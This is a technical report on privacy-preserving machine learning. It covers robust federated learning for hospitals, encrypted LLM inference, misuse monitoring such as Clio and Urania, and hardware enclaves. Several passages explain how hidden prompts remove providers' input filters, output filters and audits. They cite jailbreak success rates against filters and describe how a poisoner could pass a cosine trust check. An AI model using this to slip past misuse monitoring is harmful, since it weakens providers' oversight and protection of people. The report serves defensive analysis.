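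The full theorem assumes that G may be 1 or more, and it covers only algorithms whose error is at most (f + 1)/(100(n − f)). Under these conditions, the middle term is at most a constant multiple of the term with G. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether combining privacy and robustness adds a separate error when hospitals have very similar data.

### Why affordable aggregation rules fall short

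Dividing the middle term by the error from privacy alone gives f/d, the number of attackers divided by the number of parameters. With five attackers and a million parameters, the extra error from combining the two protections is five millionths of the error that the hospitals' local noise already causes. Robustness then adds almost no further error, apart from the error due to differences between hospitals.

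This holds only if the server uses a good enough aggregation rule. For the ordinary median and similar rules, the error bound that Allouah and colleagues could prove has an extra factor of d in the middle term. The ratio then becomes f, so with five attackers the extra error could be five times the error from privacy alone. The median may do better in practice, but a hospital facing an unknown attack can rely only on the bound.

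The rules differ in how they measure scatter. Independent noise with a spread of σ on each of d parameters adds about dσ² to the total variance of the updates, but only about σ²(1 + d/(n − f)) in any single direction, which is much less when there are many hospitals. An attacker who moves the average far increases the scatter in the direction of the move. A rule that uses the direction with the most scatter can therefore limit the attack without treating all the noise as a sign of an attack.

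Smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA), which Allouah and colleagues introduced, does this by trying every possible group of honest hospitals.

1. The server lists every group of n − f updates.
2. For each group, it finds the direction in which the updates differ most and calculates their variance along it.
3. It selects the group with the smallest such variance and averages its updates.

Their full training method also has each hospital send a running average of its recent noisy gradients instead of only the latest one. Averaging cancels some of the noise before the server compares the updates, so the attacker has less noise to hide in. For problems with a single well-defined minimum (strongly convex problems), the method's error matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor. Training a deep network is not a strongly convex problem, and the team proved a weaker kind of guarantee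 for that case.

SMEA quickly becomes impractical to compute. With five attackers among 20 hospitals there are 15,504 groups to check, and with ten among 100 there are about 17 trillion. The work for each group grows with d³, so doubling the number of parameters, d, multiplies that work by eight. The team tested SMEA on a model with 69 parameters.

A successor called CAF avoids checking every group. In their position paper, Allouah and colleagues report that its computing time grows in proportion to the number of attackers, while its error remains optimal in theory. But the time still grows with d³, which is 10¹⁸ for a network with a million parameters. The experiments with CAF had not gone beyond Fashion-MNIST.

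CAF's accuracy also depends on the assumption that honest participants can share secret random numbers. Two hospitals can then add noise that is large in each of their updates but cancels when the server combines them. This brings the accuracy close to what a trusted server could achieve. It also makes each hospital depend on its partners, because a malicious partner can tell the server what noise they shared. If the server discards one partner's update, the other's noise no longer cancels completely.

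Much of the practical conflict between local noise and robustness comes from the amount of computation that robust rules need. To compute a median, the server only has to sort n numbers for each parameter. This is feasible for a large network, but the median gives a poor guarantee under noise. The known rules with the best guarantee are too slow to use on a network that large.

### Running a robust rule on encrypted updates

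Secure aggregation can also reduce the noise. If a trusted server would add noise with a certain spread to the sum, 20 hospitals can each add noise with about 22% of that spread, and the total noise will be the same. This smaller amount of noise protects each update only weakly, but nobody sees the individual updates. The hospitals get nearly the same accuracy as with a trusted server, but the server again can't check individual updates for poison. Cryptographers have tried to solve this by letting the server apply a robust rule to updates it can't read.

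Choffrut and colleagues computed a trimmed mean entirely under homomorphic encryption in *Towards Practical Homomorphic Aggregation in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (2024). Allouah and colleagues report that accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 matched that of training without encryption. However, combining one round of updates from nine participants took more than two minutes for a model with 713,000 parameters. This was 110 times slower than an encrypted average without protection from poisoning, even though that average involved a larger model.

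Sorting takes up much of this time. Homomorphic encryption handles addition easily, but comparing two hidden numbers takes a long series of multiplications. With nine participants, comparing every pair requires 36 comparisons per parameter, or about 26 million for the whole model. Choffrut and colleagues reduced the time to 39 seconds by using only a random subset of participants in each round. Aggregation over 1,000 training rounds would then take about 11 hours, compared with more than 33 hours with all participants. A few hospitals might accept that, but the method would be hard to extend to thousands of participants or billions of parameters.

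Encryption also requires deciding who holds the key. If all the hospitals share one key, any hospital that obtained the others' encrypted updates from the server could read them. Separate keys avoid this but make it harder to compute across the updates. The decrypted result can also reveal private information, since a median may be exactly one hospital's value.

### Comparing updates with the server's own data

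Mai and colleagues' system, RFLPA, avoids sorting. The server holds a small set of clean examples, about 200 in their discussion, and uses it to judge the participants' updates. Each participant splits its update into shares and distributes them among the others. Reconstructing the result requires a large enough group of shares, and a smaller group reveals nothing.

1. The server trains on its clean examples and sends the resulting update to the participants. Each participant rescales its own update to the same length and distributes the shares, encrypted, through the server.
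2. The participants compute on the shares, and the server reconstructs only the length of each update and its cosine similarity to the server's own. The cosine is 1 if two updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
3. The server uses the cosine as a trust score and replaces negative scores with zero.
4. The participants weight the shares by these scores, and the server reconstructs the weighted average.

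Because every update has the same length, an attacker can't multiply a malicious update to dominate the average. In Mai and colleagues' tests, RFLPA was 74% accurate on CIFAR-10 without attackers and 69% accurate when 30% of participants were malicious, under either attack. On Fashion-MNIST, its accuracy fell from 84% to 82%. Without attackers, the trimmed mean was 2 points more accurate than RFLPA on both datasets. With 30% malicious participants, RFLPA was much more accurate, but part of that advantage comes from the server's clean data, which the trimmed mean doesn't use.

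The attacks were also fairly crude. An update of random numbers barely aligns with the server's update, so its trust score is close to zero. A backdoor attacker could score higher by copying the server's direction and adding a malicious component at right angles to it. If that component is half as long as the copied part, the cosine is still about 0.89. The check therefore gives the update almost full weight, although the rescaling limits the harm from any one such update.

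For a model with 1.6 million parameters, each participant exchanged about 82.5 megabytes per round, regardless of the number of participants. Sending the raw parameters once, at four bytes each, would take 6.4 megabytes. The overhead is still at least 75% less than that of BREA, an earlier system that also computes on shares. BREA identifies outliers by the distances between updates and doesn't require clean data on the server.

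A hospital consortium can probably collect 200 clean X-rays easily, but they must represent the patients of all its members. If they all come from one hospital, the system may give low trust scores to honest hospitals with different patients. The server also learns from the scores how closely each hospital's data resembles the clean X-rays. RFLPA doesn't protect the scores or the finished model with differential privacy. Mai and colleagues expect that limiting what the scores reveal could reduce accuracy.

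### Making participants prove that their updates are clean

Nguyen and Thai moved the check to the participants. Each hospital tests its own update for a backdoor and sends the server a zero-knowledge proof that the update passed, which reveals nothing else about it. The hospital also sends a commitment, which hides the update but prevents the hospital from changing it later. The server can add the commitments together without seeing the individual updates. After decrypting the sum of the updates, it checks that this sum matches the sum of the commitments. This prevents a hospital from proving that one update is clean and contributing another.

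In the proof, the hospital splits its update into three parts and simulates three computers that run the test together. It then shows the server the records of two of those computers. The server learns nothing about the update from two records, but it can detect a false simulation at least a third of the time. Each repetition multiplies a cheater's chance of passing by at most two thirds.

On a laptop processor, generating a proof for a small three-layer MNIST network took more than five minutes when a false proof had a 6% chance of passing, and about seven minutes when the chance was 3%. The server needed about 3.5 minutes to check 100 proofs at the 3% level. Even 3% is weak security for this design because the participant runs the hash function that determines which records to reveal. A cheater can therefore try again in private until a false proof passes, which takes about 33 attempts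 on average. Reducing the chance to one in a trillion would require roughly 68 repetitions instead of nine, and at the measured speed, each proof would take nearly an hour.

The proof is also only as reliable as the test behind it. Nguyen and Thai's test looks for a neuron that stays inactive on clean images, because such a neuron may contain a backdoor. It removes the least active neuron and checks whether accuracy falls. An attacker who knows the test could try to place the backdoor in neurons that clean images also activate. The method can use a better test, but a more complicated one would take longer to prove.

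### How one scheme leaked the updates it was meant to hide

Some systems divide the work between two servers and assume that the servers don't collude. One such system, ShieldFL (Ma et al., 2022), encrypts the updates and scores them by cosine similarity. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (Wu, Luo et al., 2025) showed that ShieldFL lets one server learn far more than it should.

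To calculate a score, the first server adds random noise to a hospital's encrypted update and to the encrypted average from the previous round. The second server decrypts both noisy values and compares them. The first server uses the same noise for both so that it can remove the noise from the score afterwards. But this also lets the second server cancel the noise by subtracting one noisy value from the other.

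Suppose the previous average was 2 for some parameter, and two hospitals now send updates of 3 and 7. The same noise is added to a hospital's update and to the average before the second server receives them. If the noise is 50 for the first hospital and 90 for the second, the server receives 53 and 52 for the first, and 97 and 92 for the second. By subtracting, it can find that the updates are 1 and 5 above the average. Every hospital receives the average to update its own model, so a single dishonest one could reveal it to the second server, which could then calculate every update exactly.

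Wu and colleagues' replacement does the multiplications under encryption and adds fresh noise only to the results, which requires a more powerful kind of homomorphic encryption. They say it cuts communication between the servers from four rounds to two. It still assumes that the servers don't collude, and it doesn't guarantee a correct result if one of them actively cheats. They also cite work showing that two similar systems, PEFL and LSFL, leak private data. In both of these and in the system being replaced, the leak came from the comparison meant to detect poisoning, so a consortium shouldn't assume that a scheme is private just because it encrypts the updates.

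Some of these methods would be practical for a group of hospitals training a modest model over a few hundred rounds. The hospitals would still need to add differential privacy to protect patients from people who query the finished model. The usual way to calculate how much noise each hospital should add assumes that the server adds up their updates. A trimmed mean discards some of them, so the hospitals would need a new privacy analysis. If they trusted a processor to keep the updates secret, they could instead run an ordinary robust rule inside an enclave and add the noise there.

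## Why hidden prompts make misuse harder to detect

If users encrypt their prompts so that the company running the model can't read them, the company can't check them for misuse, just as a server can't check hospitals' hidden updates for poison. The company can still see who sends prompts, when, and how many. The cryptography this requires is still too slow for ordinary chat with large language models, but any method that hides both prompts and replies from the company prevents the same checks.

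### The checks in an ordinary service

Suppose the hospital consortium pays an outside provider for a chat assistant that drafts reports, and one user asks it how to poison someone without leaving a trace. The prompt first reaches a gateway, which identifies the caller and enforces rate limits and content policies (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026, *From Models to Services*). An input filter, often a smaller language model, then reads the prompt and blocks it if it looks like a forbidden request. If the prompt gets through, the main model may still refuse, because its developer trained it to. An output filter reads the reply before the user sees it. Staff can later review the account, notice that the same user made five similar requests last week, and close it.

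Now suppose the user encrypts the prompt, the provider runs the model without decrypting it, and only the user can decrypt the reply.

| Check | What remains when only the user holds the key |
|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Works as before |
| Rate limit | Works as before |
| Input filter | Lost, because the provider can't read the prompt |
| The model's own refusal | Still works, but the provider doesn't know it happened |
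| Output filter | Lost, because the provider can't read the reply |
| Account review | Covers times and volumes only |

The filters that providers lose when prompts are hidden vary in strength. Zhou and colleagues report that more than 3,000 hours of attempted attacks produced no universal jailbreak against one pair of input and output filters. They also cite a study in which attacks bypassed all 12 of the jailbreak and injection defences tested, most of them more than 90% of the time. But even a weak filter leaves a record of blocked attempts, which can lead the provider to an attacker before an attempt succeeds.

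### Why users want to hide their prompts

Zhou and colleagues cite an analysis of real conversations that found people often tell chatbots personal and sensitive things. They also cite evidence that language models can infer facts such as a writer's location and income from ordinary text, so anyone who holds the chat logs can profile users.

Stored prompts can also leak. In 2024, an audit of 17 commercial providers found that eight kept recent prompts in a cache to answer similar ones faster, and that seven of these shared the cache between customers. A customer of those seven could test guesses about someone else's prompt by timing the replies. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access a DeepSeek database containing chat histories.

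Courts can demand prompts too. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because the New York Times and other publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. If a provider never has users' prompts in readable form, it can't leak them or hand them over to a court.

### How a model runs on encrypted data

With homomorphic encryption, the user's computer turns the prompt into numbers, encrypts them and keeps the key. Much of a language model's computation is multiplying these numbers by the model's parameters and adding the results, which the server can do directly on the encrypted data. For harder steps, such as the comparisons that slowed the encrypted trimmed mean, the server has to approximate them with polynomials, which require only addition and multiplication.

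In *HE-Guardrail*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, under homomorphic encryption. They replaced one of its non-linear functions with a polynomial of degree 127. The encryption in their setup also allows only 17 successive multiplications before the server must refresh the encrypted data in a slow step called bootstrapping. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) likewise identifies the non-linear steps as the barrier and concludes that homomorphic encryption doesn't scale well to large language models.

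Two-server computation, a form of secure multi-party computation, avoids much of this work. Suppose one of the numbers in the prompt is 7. The user's computer splits it into two shares, sending 12 to one server and −5 to the other. If the model multiplies this number by 3, each server multiplies its own share by 3. The results, 36 and −15, add up to 21, which is 7 times 3. Neither server can work out the original number from its own share.

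*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) makes the harder steps faster. Before the prompt arrives, a trusted dealer chooses a random mask, such as 50, and gives each server a key made for that mask. The servers then reveal to each other only the masked number, which is 57 if the original number is 7. They use their keys to turn it into shares of an answer, such as whether the original number is above zero. The dealer must never reuse a mask, since that would cause the same kind of leak as in ShieldFL. Both servers must also follow the protocol and not collude.

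### What encrypted inference costs

Running a full language model under homomorphic encryption takes 10,000 to 100,000 times as long as running it on unencrypted text, according to *LLM-Redactor* (2026). A reply that normally takes one second would therefore take about 3 to 28 hours.

Two-server computation is much faster. The table shows what FuseFSS needed to run each of four language models once, with one graphics processor per server.

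| Model | Input length | Time | Data exchanged, per server | One-time keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 128 tokens | 1.1 s | 0.8 GB | 12 GB |
| GPT-Neo | 128 tokens | 5.1 s | 3.9 GB | 66 GB |
| LLaMA-7B | 64 tokens | 8.9 s | not reported | 134 GB |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 64 tokens | 10.6 s | not reported | 160 GB |

A token is a word or part of a word, so 64 tokens is only a few sentences. A chat reply takes one run per token, although later runs can reuse some of the earlier work. The times also leave out preparing the keys, which took about five seconds for LLaMA-7B. Encryption hardly affected accuracy in tests on smaller models, where scores stayed within 0.6 points of those from ordinary computation.

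Distance between the servers adds to the delay. For BERT-base, a small model that classifies text, Ma and colleagues measured 1.1 seconds, but projected 3.4 seconds over a fast local network and 9.9 seconds over a slower long-distance one. The longest time may be the most realistic, since servers run by separate organisations are less likely to collude.

This overhead currently makes hidden prompts impractical for large-scale misuse, but methods with less overhead could change that. For example, *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses an enclave to hide both prompt and reply from the cloud provider.

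### Access control, rate limits and output audits

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that more efficient private inference could complicate abuse prevention that relies on seeing users' queries. They suggest that providers control access, limit how often each user can send prompts, and audit outputs at service endpoints meant to reveal them. How well these measures work depends on who holds the decryption key.

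Access control still works if the user alone holds the key. A provider can admit only registered doctors, for instance, and this deters people who don't want to attach their name to a request. But if an approved doctor, or someone who has stolen the doctor's password, starts asking for something dangerous, the provider can't read the prompts and has to learn of the misuse from someone else, such as a victim or the police.

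Rate limits also work, but mainly against misuse that needs many prompts. With a limit of 100 prompts a day per account, a spammer who wants a million messages in a day, one per prompt, would need 10,000 accounts. The same limit would not stop a poisoner who needs only one answer.

If only the user can decrypt the model's reply, no one else can audit it. If the provider decrypts it, the audit works, but the user loses much of their privacy. For example, a draft letter about a patient's HIV treatment reveals the diagnosis even if the prompt stays secret.

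The hospital could hold the key on behalf of its staff. Its gateway would filter each prompt before encrypting it, and filter the reply after decrypting it. The provider could read neither, and the hospital could still catch misuse by an employee. This wouldn't detect misuse by members of the public who use their own keys, or by a hospital that was itself malicious.

### Filtering a prompt without reading it

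Min and colleagues tried to restore the input filter by running it on the encrypted prompt. The filter produces an encrypted verdict g, which is 1 for a safe prompt and 0 for a harmful one. The server then combines the model's reply Y with a prepared refusal R:

result = g·Y + (1 − g)·R + noise

The user gets the reply if the filter's verdict, g, is 1, and the refusal if g is 0. Because the encrypted calculation is approximate, g can be 0.01 instead of 0, which would leave a faint trace of the blocked reply that the user could read after decrypting the result. To hide this trace, the server adds random noise larger than the trace, but only when the filter blocks a prompt.

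In a test on 2,215 jailbreak prompts and conversations, three filters gave the same verdict on encrypted data as on readable text 99.7% of the time, so encryption barely affected them. But the filters didn't stop many attacks. Without a filter, attacks succeeded 11.0% of the time on average across six types of attack, since the model refused most harmful requests by itself. The best filter, Llama Guard, reduced this to 7.1%, and the other two made almost no difference. All three let through at least 98.5% of the attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages.

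Llama Guard also blocked 1.8% of harmless prompts. Running it separately took about 140 gibibytes of extra graphics memory. Packing it with the main model avoided this but halved the number of requests the server could handle at once.

A bigger weakness is that only the user sees the refusal. The user can rewrite the prompt and try again, and the provider has no record of the blocked attempt. If each attempt had an independent 7.1% chance of success, a user who made 20 attempts would have about a 77% chance of succeeding at least once. An ordinary service could have suspended the account by then. The design also relies on the user's computer following the encryption protocol correctly, so it doesn't cover users who tamper with the encrypted data.

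Two-server computation could solve part of this problem. The servers can reconstruct any value together, so they could be set up to reveal only the filter's decision. The provider could then count blocked prompts and suspend an account after several. It would still be unable to check whether the filter had been wrong, and it would have to pay to run a second model under encryption.

Users who mainly want to hide names can change the prompt before sending it, which takes less computation. One technique in *LLM-Redactor* replaces each eligible word with a similar one with probability 1/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 4, this changes about 1.8% of eligible words, and at ε = 1 about 27%, which could easily change the meaning of a medical question. The provider can still read the altered prompt, so its filters keep working. Zhou and colleagues note that such methods protect explicit identifiers better than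 they protect the meaning of a request.

### When encryption and robustness work together

Encryption is easier to combine with a defence that the user wants. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SecPE*, combined homomorphic encryption with prompt ensembling, which protects a model against altered text by asking the same question in several ways:

1. The user puts the text into several templates, such as "It was ___" and "All in all, it was ___" for a film review, and encrypts each version.
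2. The server runs the model on every version and adds up the encrypted scores for each possible label.
3. The server finds the label with the highest total and returns only that label, still encrypted.

An alteration that misleads the model with one template may fail with another, so the total across templates is harder to manipulate. The server returns only a single label because the full scores would make membership inference easier.

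Finding the highest score is easy on readable data but slow under encryption. An earlier method, Phoenix, needs 257 approximate comparisons for 256 scores. SecPE uses a kind of knockout tournament that needs only nine. In a separate test, this made the step 20.8 times faster. The gain was smaller in the full system, where the step's time fell from 2,060 to 891 seconds. Zhang and colleagues give the total overhead of ensembling as 2.5% in their summary and 3.8% in their results. Both figures seem low for a method that runs the model on several versions of each input.

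SecPE averaged 56.7% on six language tasks with deliberately altered text, compared with 50.9% for encrypted inference with one template, and scored higher on five of the six. On unaltered text, SecPE averaged 77.9%, compared with 80.8% for the one-template system. The two systems were also trained differently, so the templates may not explain the whole gain on altered text.

SecPE could help a doctor whose AI assistant reads a referral letter that someone else has tampered with. It doesn't protect against a malicious user, because the user supplies the templates and can choose ones that suit the attack.

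### Watching trends instead of individuals

A provider that can read prompts may still want to limit what its staff see. Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2024, summarises conversations in layers:

1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other identifying details.
2. A program groups similar summaries and discards groups that are too small.
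3. The language model writes a description of each remaining group, again without private details.
4. A final automated check removes descriptions that still contain private information, and analysts browse the rest.

Clio can reveal misuse that a filter would miss. Anthropic reported that Clio exposed a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the company's rules. But Clio's privacy protection depends on the language model following instructions and on the minimum group size, and neither gives a mathematical guarantee.

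Urania, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds differential privacy. It uses a differentially private method to group conversations and noisy counts to choose keywords for each group. A language model then writes each group's description from these keywords alone, so the privacy guarantee also covers the descriptions.

Both systems can miss a single dangerous user. If one conversation in a million is about poisoning someone, Clio may discard it because its group is too small, or place it in a large toxicology group whose description reflects the typical conversation. Urania's differential privacy guarantee caps how much one conversation can change the chance that the report mentions poisoning, so the report can't reliably expose the poisoner.

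A provider can use such summaries to discover new kinds of misuse and train a filter to look for them in each prompt. However, both the summaries and the filter require a machine that can process unencrypted text. Misuse filters that run inside an enclave, such as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, rely on the processor to hide that text from the operator.

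## How hardware protection works, what it costs and how it has failed

An enclave relies on the processor to hide data from whoever runs the machine, so the user must trust the companies that made the chips, wrote the program and published its fingerprint. On well-tuned servers, the protection slows computation by a few percent, far less than homomorphic encryption does. But enclaves have failed repeatedly. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted the keys used for remote attestation with equipment that cost under $1,000. The chip makers replied that their products were never meant to stop such attacks.

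### One request through a confidential service

Suppose a doctor asks a hosted assistant to summarise a referral letter. The assistant runs in an enclave on a cloud company's server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design for such a service. In simplified form, the request goes through these steps:

1. Measure. When the server starts the enclave, the processor computes a fingerprint of the program (a hash), which changes if anyone alters a single character of the code.
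2. Sign. The program creates a secret key and a matching public key inside the enclave. The processor then signs the attestation, which contains the fingerprint and the public key.
3. Check. The doctor's computer confirms that the signature traces back to the chip maker and that the fingerprint belongs to an approved program. It also rejects any enclave in debug mode, in which the operator could watch the program run.
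4. Release the key. The doctor's computer encrypts the letter with a new key and locks that key with the enclave's public key. Only the secret key inside the enclave can unlock it.
5. Compute. The enclave decrypts the letter, encrypts it again for the graphics processor (GPU) and sends it over. The GPU, which has its own attestation, decrypts the letter in protected memory and runs the model.
6. Return. The enclave encrypts the summary so that only the doctor's computer can read it, and should then erase its own copies.

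The model's owner can use the same check to keep the model secret from the cloud company. The owner stores the model encrypted, and a key service releases the key only to an enclave with the right attestation. But if the key service runs in the same cloud, anyone who takes over the owner's account can edit the service's rules and decrypt the model.

### What each step takes for granted

The fingerprint covers only what the processor measures. Guo, Pietzuch and colleagues point out in *Trustworthy AI using Confidential Federated Learning* that when an enclave holds a whole virtual machine, the processor may measure only the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system. The operator could then change software that loads later without changing the fingerprint. One solution is to give the enclave a list of every program it is allowed to run and include that list in the measurement.

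A matching fingerprint also doesn't show that the program is safe. Someone has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the file that runs. Without this check, whoever builds the program could add a few lines that copy out the letters. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file.

The attestation is reliable only if the signing key in the chip stays secret. Anyone who extracts the key can sign a false statement about any program, even one running on an ordinary computer.

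The list of approved programs must also stay current. An old version with a known flaw still produces a genuine attestation, so an attacker could deliberately run that version and exploit the flaw. Once a version is retired, the key service and the doctor's computer must both stop accepting it.

Traffic must also stay encrypted until it reaches the enclave. Many web services decrypt traffic at a front server and then pass it on. If a confidential service does this, the cloud company can read every prompt even though the model runs in an enclave. Such a service protects the model but not the user's prompts, so a hospital should ask where decryption happens.

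The table shows whom the doctor relies on.

| Party | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Chip makers | The chip fails to isolate memory, or its signing key leaks |
| Author of the program | The program stores the letter, or has a bug that lets an attacker in |
| Builder of the program | The finished file doesn't match the source code |
| Publisher of the fingerprints | The approved list includes a malicious program |
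| Operator of the data centre | Someone tampers with the server's hardware |

In the threat model of Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper, the attacker controls the network, the storage and all of the server outside the enclave. The user, the model's owner and the cloud company each treat the other two as possible attackers.

The paper is less strict about the enclave itself. It lists hardware flaws and physical attacks as risks that the service inherits from its suppliers, and notes that a threat model may exclude some of them. It also quotes an industry group, the Confidential Computing Consortium, which aims to make attacks by a machine's owner or operator not "economically or logically viable", a weaker aim than making them impossible.

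### What Intel, AMD and NVIDIA chips protect

Intel's older technology, SGX, protects a single program, while Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. With SEV-SNP, each virtual machine has its own encrypted part of the server's memory, which the software that manages the virtual machines can't decrypt (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

Protecting a whole machine makes it easier to move existing software into an enclave. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found TDX considerably easier to use than SGX. But the user has to trust much more code, since a flaw anywhere in the operating system could expose the letter.

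These processors protect only what runs on the CPU, while large models run on GPUs. NVIDIA's Hopper-generation H100 GPU sets aside a protected region of its memory and uses a hardware firewall to keep the host CPU out. It works with a TDX or SEV-SNP enclave on the CPU, and data passing between the two chips is encrypted. A GPU without such features can be attached to a CPU enclave, but data then reaches it unencrypted, an arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "not airtight".

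Researchers disagree about whether the H100's unencrypted memory is a weakness. Chrapek and colleagues count it as one, but Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, regard the memory as safe because it sits in the same package as the processor, where it is hard to tamper with. Chrapek and colleagues also report that the direct links between H100s are unprotected, so confidential traffic has to take a slower route through the host. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts those links.

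### Services from Apple, Google and WhatsApp

Phone makers use similar designs for AI features that are too demanding to run on a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers that may use a person's data only to answer the request and must keep nothing afterwards. Even Apple's staff should not be able to see the data while the server processes it. According to a passage quoted by the technology writer Gruber (2024), Apple also left out remote login and debugging tools because they would give an attacker too many ways in.

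Apple publishes a log of every software release for these servers. An iPhone lets a server decrypt its request only if the server's attested software matches an entry in the log. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for downloading each release, checking the log and running the server software on a Mac. Apple could still publish a malicious release, but outsiders could then download and examine it.

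Trail of Bits' independent review, *PCC* (2024), judged the design far better than many others but questioned the promise to retain nothing. The promise can hold while a model answers requests, but not if the same system trains models, because a trained model retains information from its data.

Apple first ran Private Cloud Compute on its own chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes extending the service to Google's data centres, where it uses Intel TDX, NVIDIA's confidential GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple says its requirements haven't changed. But users of this version rely on hardware and software from four companies instead of one, and a flaw in any of it might expose a request.

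Google's *Private AI Compute* runs Gemini models for features on Pixel phones, such as summaries of voice recordings. The phone connects to AMD servers protected by SEV-SNP, and the models run on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. In a technical brief, Google describes the security of its TPU platform as "comparable to a typical TEE" (trusted execution environment). Only attested programs can run there, administrators can't access them, and the servers verify one another before exchanging data.

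TechInformed reports that an outside auditor validated the initial design. The audit is useful evidence about the version the auditor saw. But Google designs the TPUs, writes the software and runs the data centre, so no other company is in a position to keep Google from the data.

Meta announced Private Processing for WhatsApp in April 2025, for optional features such as summaries of unread messages. Meta says that requests pass through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address, and then reach confidential virtual machines with confidential GPUs. The phone compares the attestation with a list of fingerprints kept by a third party. Meta could therefore add a secret version of the program to the list only if that third party cooperated or made a mistake.

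### What protection costs when a model answers requests

In published measurements, hardware protection reduces a server's throughput, the amount of text it produces per second, by anywhere from almost nothing to more than a third. The table gives each loss as a share of the same server's throughput without protection.

| Study | Hardware and conditions | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, a 7-billion-parameter model | 4 to 8% |
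| Wang and colleagues | One H100, two models under rising load | 10 to 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One Blackwell GPU, standard software | 34 to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One Blackwell GPU, modified software | usually under 2% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight Blackwell GPUs, tuned, long replies | 1.5 to 3% |

The second row comes from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) report the loss as 11.5 to 20.2% because they divided the drop in throughput by the protected server's throughput instead of the ordinary server's. In one test, the ordinary server completed 1.54 requests per second and the protected one 1.32, which is a loss of 14%, but they report 16.7%.

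The difference in arithmetic explains only part of the gap between the two H100 studies. The studies also used different models, loads and host processors (AMD in one, Intel in the other), and Wang and colleagues didn't trace where the time went. Chrapek and colleagues found that the loss shrank from about 7.5% to 4.4% as the GPU handled longer inputs and more requests at once.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same server with protection on and off. They found that the calculations themselves hardly slowed down, and that most of the performance loss on a single GPU came from communication between the CPU and the GPU.

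To produce each token, the CPU sends the GPU a series of instructions. Protection adds about 12 microseconds to each one, because it travels through an encrypted channel. In one test the software sent about 185 instructions per token, so the delay was

185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

A step that had taken 4.5 milliseconds now took 6.8. When the GPU works on many conversations at once, each step takes longer but needs about the same number of instructions, so the same 2.2-millisecond delay would add only 15% to a 15-millisecond step. Software can also record the whole series of instructions once and have the GPU replay it, which removes most of the delay. In a test program that imitated a language model, replaying the instructions reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

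The loss of 34 to 39% has another cause. Ordinary serving software copies each finished token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. With protection on, the GPU sat idle until each copy finished. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread so the two could overlap again. In tests of a 72-billion-parameter model on the modified software, the loss was too small to measure in most cases and 6.5% in the worst.

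When a model runs on several GPUs, encrypting the links between them adds overhead that software can't remove. Most of it occurs in the first stage of a request, when the GPUs process the prompt together. On eight GPUs, protection reduced throughput by about 14% when replies were 256 tokens long, but by only about 3% at 2,048 tokens. A hospital that uses the assistant to sort letters into categories, with one-word answers, should therefore expect a larger slowdown than one that uses it to draft long reports.

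Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which appears to sell confidential AI services and so has an interest in low figures. They say NVIDIA reports similar results, but NVIDIA has the same interest. Their paper is still useful because it explains what produces both the low and the high figures, so buyers can check whether their own software has the changes that the 1 to 3% figure depends on. Intel supplied hardware and financial support for Chrapek and colleagues' study.

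Average losses can also understate the delay when a protected server fills up. In Wang and colleagues' tests of a 30-billion-parameter model, the protected server reached its limit at 32 simultaneous requests, while the ordinary one still had room. At that load, users typically waited 20.8 seconds for the first token on the protected server and 2.9 seconds on the ordinary one. Once both servers were full, the waits differed by only about 10%. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25% more capacity as a starting point.

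A small model may not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter model in a TDX enclave on one Intel processor, which reduced throughput by 5.5 to 10.7% compared with the unprotected machine. With few simultaneous requests and short inputs, renting a confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as renting the processor. The processor's price advantage disappeared once the server handled about 128 requests together. Spreading a model over two processors raised the throughput loss from TDX to between 12 and 24%, partly because the link between them is encrypted too.

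### Training on several GPUs

Training exchanges far more data between GPUs than answering requests does. In a common method, each GPU holds a full copy of the model, processes different records and then shares its gradients with the others. The GPUs pass pieces of the gradients around a ring until all of them have the total. With n GPUs, each one has to encrypt or decrypt

4 × (n − 1)

times per exchange. GPT-2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, needed 142 exchanges in each training step. With four GPUs that comes to 4 × 3 × 142 = 1,704 operations per GPU.

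Lee and colleagues estimated that this would make training on four GPUs 8.7 times slower on average, and almost 42 times slower for GPT-2-XL. Sending the gradients in fewer, larger batches reduced the GPT-2-XL slowdown to about three times. On two GPUs, a method that instead divides the model's parameters between the GPUs was only 21% slower with encryption than without it.

However, Lee and colleagues had no working system with several protected GPUs, because NVIDIA hadn't released the necessary drivers. They wrote their own encryption software and added it to ordinary training. Their check against a real H100 used only one GPU, so it couldn't confirm the overhead of encrypting traffic between GPUs.

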